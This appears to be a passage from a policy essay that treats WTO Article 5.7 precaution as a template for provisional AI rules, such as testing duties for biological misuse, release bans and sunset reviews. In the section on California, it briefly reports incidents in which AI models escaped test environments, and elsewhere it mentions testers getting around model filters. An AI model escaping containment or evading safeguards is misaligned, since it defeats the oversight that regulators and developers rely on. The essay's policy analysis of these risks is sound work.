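A government that starts with light duties and adds heavier ones later needs a procedure for deciding when the evidence has changed enough to justify them. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which judges have interpreted at length, provides one. It lets a government act on limited evidence as long as it uses the information it has, looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

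### How far AI resembles food

Regulators of food imports and of AI both want to restrict products before scientists have established how dangerous they are, and others have reason to suspect the motives of both. An importing country may cite health in order to protect its farmers. An AI safety rule may protect a large developer from rivals that can't afford the paperwork, or a domestic developer from foreign ones. The comparison that exposed Australia's salmon ban would also work for AI. If a testing rule covered a foreign model but exempted a domestic one that was equally capable in virology, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference.

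The resemblance is weaker for the hazard itself. Fire blight changed so little that decades of research on it were still relevant when Japan's case reached the WTO. AI models change within months, and developers had released better ones before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices appeared. Evidence about AI can therefore become insufficient again even if nobody finds a flaw in it.

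This is less of a problem for biological misuse than for loss of control. Biologists have long studied pathogens, and only AI's contribution is new. An assessor can divide the path from a chatbot's answer to an outbreak into steps, much as Australia did for apples. Nobody can yet do this as confidently for loss of control.

An importing government can buy beef and test it, but an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its model, including versions without safeguards and records of internal tests. Article 5.7 makes the government responsible for seeking more information, which works badly if a company can refuse to share it, as the EU found with the hormone MGA. An AI version of the article would have to let the government pass part of that duty on to developers.

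Food regulators can start from the Codex standards. WTO judges presume that a measure is lawful if it conforms to an international standard, and a government that wants more protection has a definite baseline to exceed. There are many AI standards, but none plays this role. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counts more than 100 from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and 31 from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. None sets a safe level of AI help with pathogens the way Codex sets safe levels of hormone residues. Such a standard would also need to be written independently of AI companies. Amodio warns that companies' influence over the technical standards for the EU AI Act could turn their own priorities into supposedly objective requirements.

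The biggest difference is that trade law is meant to protect foreign sellers. *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* (Marceau and Trachtman, 2014) quotes the governments that planned the first international code on product standards in the 1970s. They agreed that the code would leave them responsible for safety and that it "merely seeks to minimize the effect of such actions on international trade". If an AI rule passes the trade-law test, the government has enough evidence to be allowed to adopt it. Whether the rule is a good idea still depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

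### Article 5.7 as a general model

Niu (2007), in *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, proposes that governments apply the article's four requirements to health and environmental risks unrelated to trade. About 150 countries had already accepted the requirements, while rival schemes for applying the precautionary principle were untested or complicated (one had ten elements and another had ten steps). Niu also thinks precaution should be temporary. If research confirms the danger, the provisional rule becomes a regular one at review, and if research refutes it, the rule ends. If there is no new evidence, the rule stays provisional.

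Niu's claim that the article works in practice is open to doubt. By 2007 WTO judges had ruled on it in three disputes, over the codling moth, fire blight and genetically modified crops, and the government that relied on it had lost every time. Those cases show that the article can stop poorly supported rules, but they don't include an example of a rule that met its requirements.

Outside the WTO, Niu would also replace the article's condition for acting, insufficient evidence, with a "lack of full scientific certainty." This would remove much of the article's value. Full certainty is always lacking, so the new condition would exclude almost nothing, and Japan's rules on apples would have met it. For AI, the original condition is better because it makes a government name what it can't assess, which also identifies the research that could end the rule.

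The four requirements do not include cost, but the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which Niu describes, do. Under these guidelines, officials should keep precautionary measures proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and follow new science. Niu wonders whether officials can apply all of these principles without conflict. They probably can't, but a general model still needs some limit on how burdensome a provisional rule can be.

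*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses precaution more ambitiously, to argue that international law obliges governments to regulate AI because of the risk to human survival. Article 5.7 lends little support to that argument, since it permits governments to act but does not require them to. The paper acknowledges that the precautionary principle's legal status is disputed, and cites a scholar who would limit it to the environment.

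### The WTO rules that could reach AI

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI models, because they are neither food nor pests, but two other WTO agreements might. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to mandatory requirements for goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to services, which probably include access to a model over the internet. A model built into a car or a medical device seems more like part of a good.

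Governments already discuss AI rules under the TBT Agreement. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, several have notified AI measures to the agreement's committee, where other countries can comment on them. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, reports that WTO members have raised 80 specific trade concerns about AI. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines whether the EU AI Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, could conflict with those two agreements.

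Neither agreement requires a risk assessment. Under the TBT Agreement, a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. Judges consider the risks of not achieving the aim, using the scientific and technical information available. A government also must not keep a rule after the circumstances that led to it have disappeared.

Under GATS, a country's main duties to open its markets apply only to services it has promised to open. Even then, it can defend a restriction as necessary to protect health or public morals. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that US bans on online gambling were necessary to protect public morals, because remote betting raised particular concerns about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. It did not ask for a scientific estimate of the risk. The United States still lost on one point, because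 it had not shown that the bans applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races.

An AI rule that can pass the SPS test therefore has better scientific support than the WTO would probably require of it.

### A duty to test for biological misuse

Suppose a legislature requires developers to give every new general-purpose model a virology exam before release. If the model matches expert virologists, the developer must also run a small trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet, and must test how easily people can get around the model's filters. The developer must report all the results to a government institute, but can then release the model whatever the results show. The requirement lasts for one year.

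A rule this light could attract support from people who usually oppose regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

To show that the evidence is insufficient, the legislature has to identify which parts of a risk assessment it can't do. The clearest example is estimating how much current models help novices in a laboratory. The 2025 trial was too small to settle this, and it tested older models. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 600 to 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. That is four or five times as many people as the 2025 trial had. The legislature could add that nobody knows how well the filters on new models would stop a determined person.

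The legislature would fail the test if it relied only on the fact that nobody can prove a model harmless, or if several large trials of current models had already found no effect. It would also fail if those trials had found a large effect, because the government could then assess the risk and would have to base an ordinary rule on that assessment.

A developer might object that it has already assessed the risk, as the EU's committees had done for genetically modified crops. Under the 2008 hormones ruling, the legislature could reply that new evidence, such as the gap Anthropic found in one of its own filters, casts doubt on the assessment.

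The legislature can cite as its available information the models' exam results and the finding that people with AI tended to get further in the laboratory before they failed. Article 5.7 also lets a government draw on other countries' measures, so the legislature can cite the EU's testing duties. The break-ins of 2026 are not relevant because they concerned computer networks. The information also has to fit the models that the rule covers. A rule that made developers of translation software run laboratory trials would repeat Japan's mistake of assessing apples together with nursery plants. The exam prevents this because models that know little virology are exempt.

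The comparison with internet users ensures that the test measures marginal risk. SB 53 has a similar safeguard, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

Complying with the testing duty produces some of the missing information, which is an advantage over most provisional measures. The government could still fail to seek the right information. If it only counted months without a biological attack, it would repeat Japan's mistake of relying on safe shipments of fruit. It would also fail if it collected reports too vague to compare, or left them unread.

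Trade secrets could also limit access to evidence. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish, though they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Under the testing duty, the institute should receive everything unredacted. It should also pay for one large trial a year, because a developer has little reason to run an expensive study that might make its own product look bad.

The deadline for the review depends on how hard the missing information is to get, and one year seems reasonable here. The 2025 trial took about eight months from the first laboratory session to publication, so a review after six months would come before the evidence was published.

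### A release ban on the same evidence

Suppose the legislature instead uses the same evidence to ban, for one year, the release of any new model that matches expert virologists. The available information and the gaps in it are the same, and the legislature can promise the same research and review. On paper, the ban meets the four requirements almost as easily as the testing duty does. The requirements determine whether a government may act on thin evidence but hardly limit how much it may do.

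Other parts of trade law do set limits. The measure needs a rational relationship to the information. Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement also rules it out if a reasonably available alternative would achieve the government's level of protection while restricting trade significantly less. A filter on questions about pathogens would let people keep using the model for everything else. But the government chooses the level of protection, so if it wanted no added risk from AI, a filter would not be enough and the ban might be allowed.

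The threshold formula is harder to satisfy. Suppose that the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, roughly the forecasters' median, that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and that AI has multiplied the risk by 1.4, the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task. AI then accounts for an expected loss of about $860 million a year, which is the most a ban could prevent. With a multiplier of 2.6, the top of the trial's range, the loss is about $1.85 billion. These numbers are rough, and a severe pandemic could cost far more than $1 trillion. But customers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, so keeping the best new models from them would probably cost more than the ban could save. If the testing duty cost $100 million a year, it would be worthwhile if the reports led to safeguards that prevented about an eighth of the $860 million loss.

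The answer changes if a particular model tests badly. Suppose a trial finds that 25% of novices succeed with the model and 5% without it, and that testers get around its filters within hours. The government could reasonably block that model until the developer fixes the filters. The evidence would be about that model, and the burden would be a delay that the developer could shorten. A ban on publishing the model's weights needs less evidence than a ban on offering it through a website, because nobody can recall published weights.

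### Designing the review

The legislature should decide in advance what each finding would do to the testing duty. Otherwise the government could renew the duty whatever it learned. One possible set of instructions is:

| Finding | Effect on the testing duty |
|---|---|
| In a large trial, novices succeed far more often with AI, such as 25% against 5% | Tighten it: models with this ability need filters that outside testers cannot easily defeat |
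| Two large trials in a row, using the latest models, rule out a doubling of the odds | Relax it: keep the exam and drop the human trials until scores rise sharply |
| Tests show that would-be attackers cannot get the materials, however good the advice | End it |
| The results are unclear | Renew it once and run a larger trial, then require a new vote |

The condition for ending the duty depends on how easily people can get the materials, rather than on how models perform in tests. Reassuring results about this year's models are only weak evidence about next year's, so they are a better reason to lighten the duty than to end it. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order, and undercover buyers could not get around the screening or find another source, better advice from a chatbot would matter much less.

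Developers should run the exams and filter tests, since they have the models first, and outside evaluators should repeat a sample of those tests. The institute should run the large trial and publish a recommendation on whether the duty should continue, but it should not make the final decision, because its budget would depend on the answer.

The review also has to keep pace with new models. If developers release one every four months, a yearly review comes after three generations, and one every four years comes after twelve. Even a year is too long to wait if a model's test results are alarming, so the institute should have to respond to those within weeks. It could order another test or ask the legislature for emergency action.

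### Review clauses in California and the EU

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both provide for reviews, but neither law expires if nobody renews it:

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | California's Department of Technology | European Commission |
| How often | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | Lists of banned and high-risk uses every year; the whole act by August 2029, then every four years |
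| What the review covers | Which models and developers the law applies to | Whether to amend the act, and how well it is working |
| Changes possible without a new law | The state can accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | The Commission can change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object |

The EU's arrangement is better at keeping definitions up to date. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and it can reconsider its designation of a particular model as a systemic risk if the developer asks after six months. But its power to adjust the threshold lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states oppose it. This is the reverse of a sunset clause, under which a rule ends unless somebody renews it.

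In California, the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that a federal law written this way would be hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can act on a recommendation fairly quickly, while Congress passes far fewer.

California has already reviewed its law, before the first report was due. Newsom ordered a study of possible changes in September 2026, and the recommendations appeared on 18 November, less than 14 months after SB 53 became law. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. It proposes that the state set safety standards, require independent testing and have the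 power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

This was a real review based on new evidence, and it happened without a deadline. The incidents are good evidence for better containment and incident reporting, but weaker evidence for limits on self-improvement, which depend more on forecasts. Every change the governor's office lists would add duties or powers. A review that follows a scandal is unlikely to look for rules that have turned out to be useless, which is one reason to schedule reviews in advance.

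### Do sunset clauses work?

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. From 1976 to the early 1980s, about three dozen American states passed laws that would close agencies unless the legislature renewed them. About a dozen of these states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures.

Legislatures can also renew a rule without learning much, or let it lapse before anyone knows whether it worked. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because politicians could not agree on a new version. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, although a study for the Justice Department had found it was too early to measure the ban's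 effect on gun violence.

The law on drug review fees is a more encouraging example. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help the Food and Drug Administration review new medicines faster, under a law that Congress has to renew every five years. The agency would lose money if the law lapsed, and the companies would lose fast reviews, so both want it renewed. Congress has used the deadline to respond to new evidence. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks, Congress renewed the fees and gave the agency more power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale.

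A sunset clause is therefore most useful when the evidence will arrive before the deadline and both sides would lose something if the rule lapsed. The testing duty could give both sides something to lose if developers that complied with it were exempt from similar state rules.

The legislature also has to plan for deadlock. The earlier hazard has a 15% probability of being real and would cause a loss of 10 a year if it is, so the expected loss without a rule is 1.5 a year. If the legislature can't agree, a rule that costs 1 a year should continue, but one that costs 5 should lapse. A cheap testing duty should therefore stay in force until the legislature votes to end it, with a compulsory vote each year, while a release ban should end automatically.

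The same distinction matters when a government neglects its research. Lang would leave a provisional measure in place and order the government to do the research. That suits the testing duty, because ending the duty would also stop the developers' reports. For a ban, losing the measure is a better penalty, because a government that can keep new models off the market without studying them has little reason to find out whether the ban is needed.
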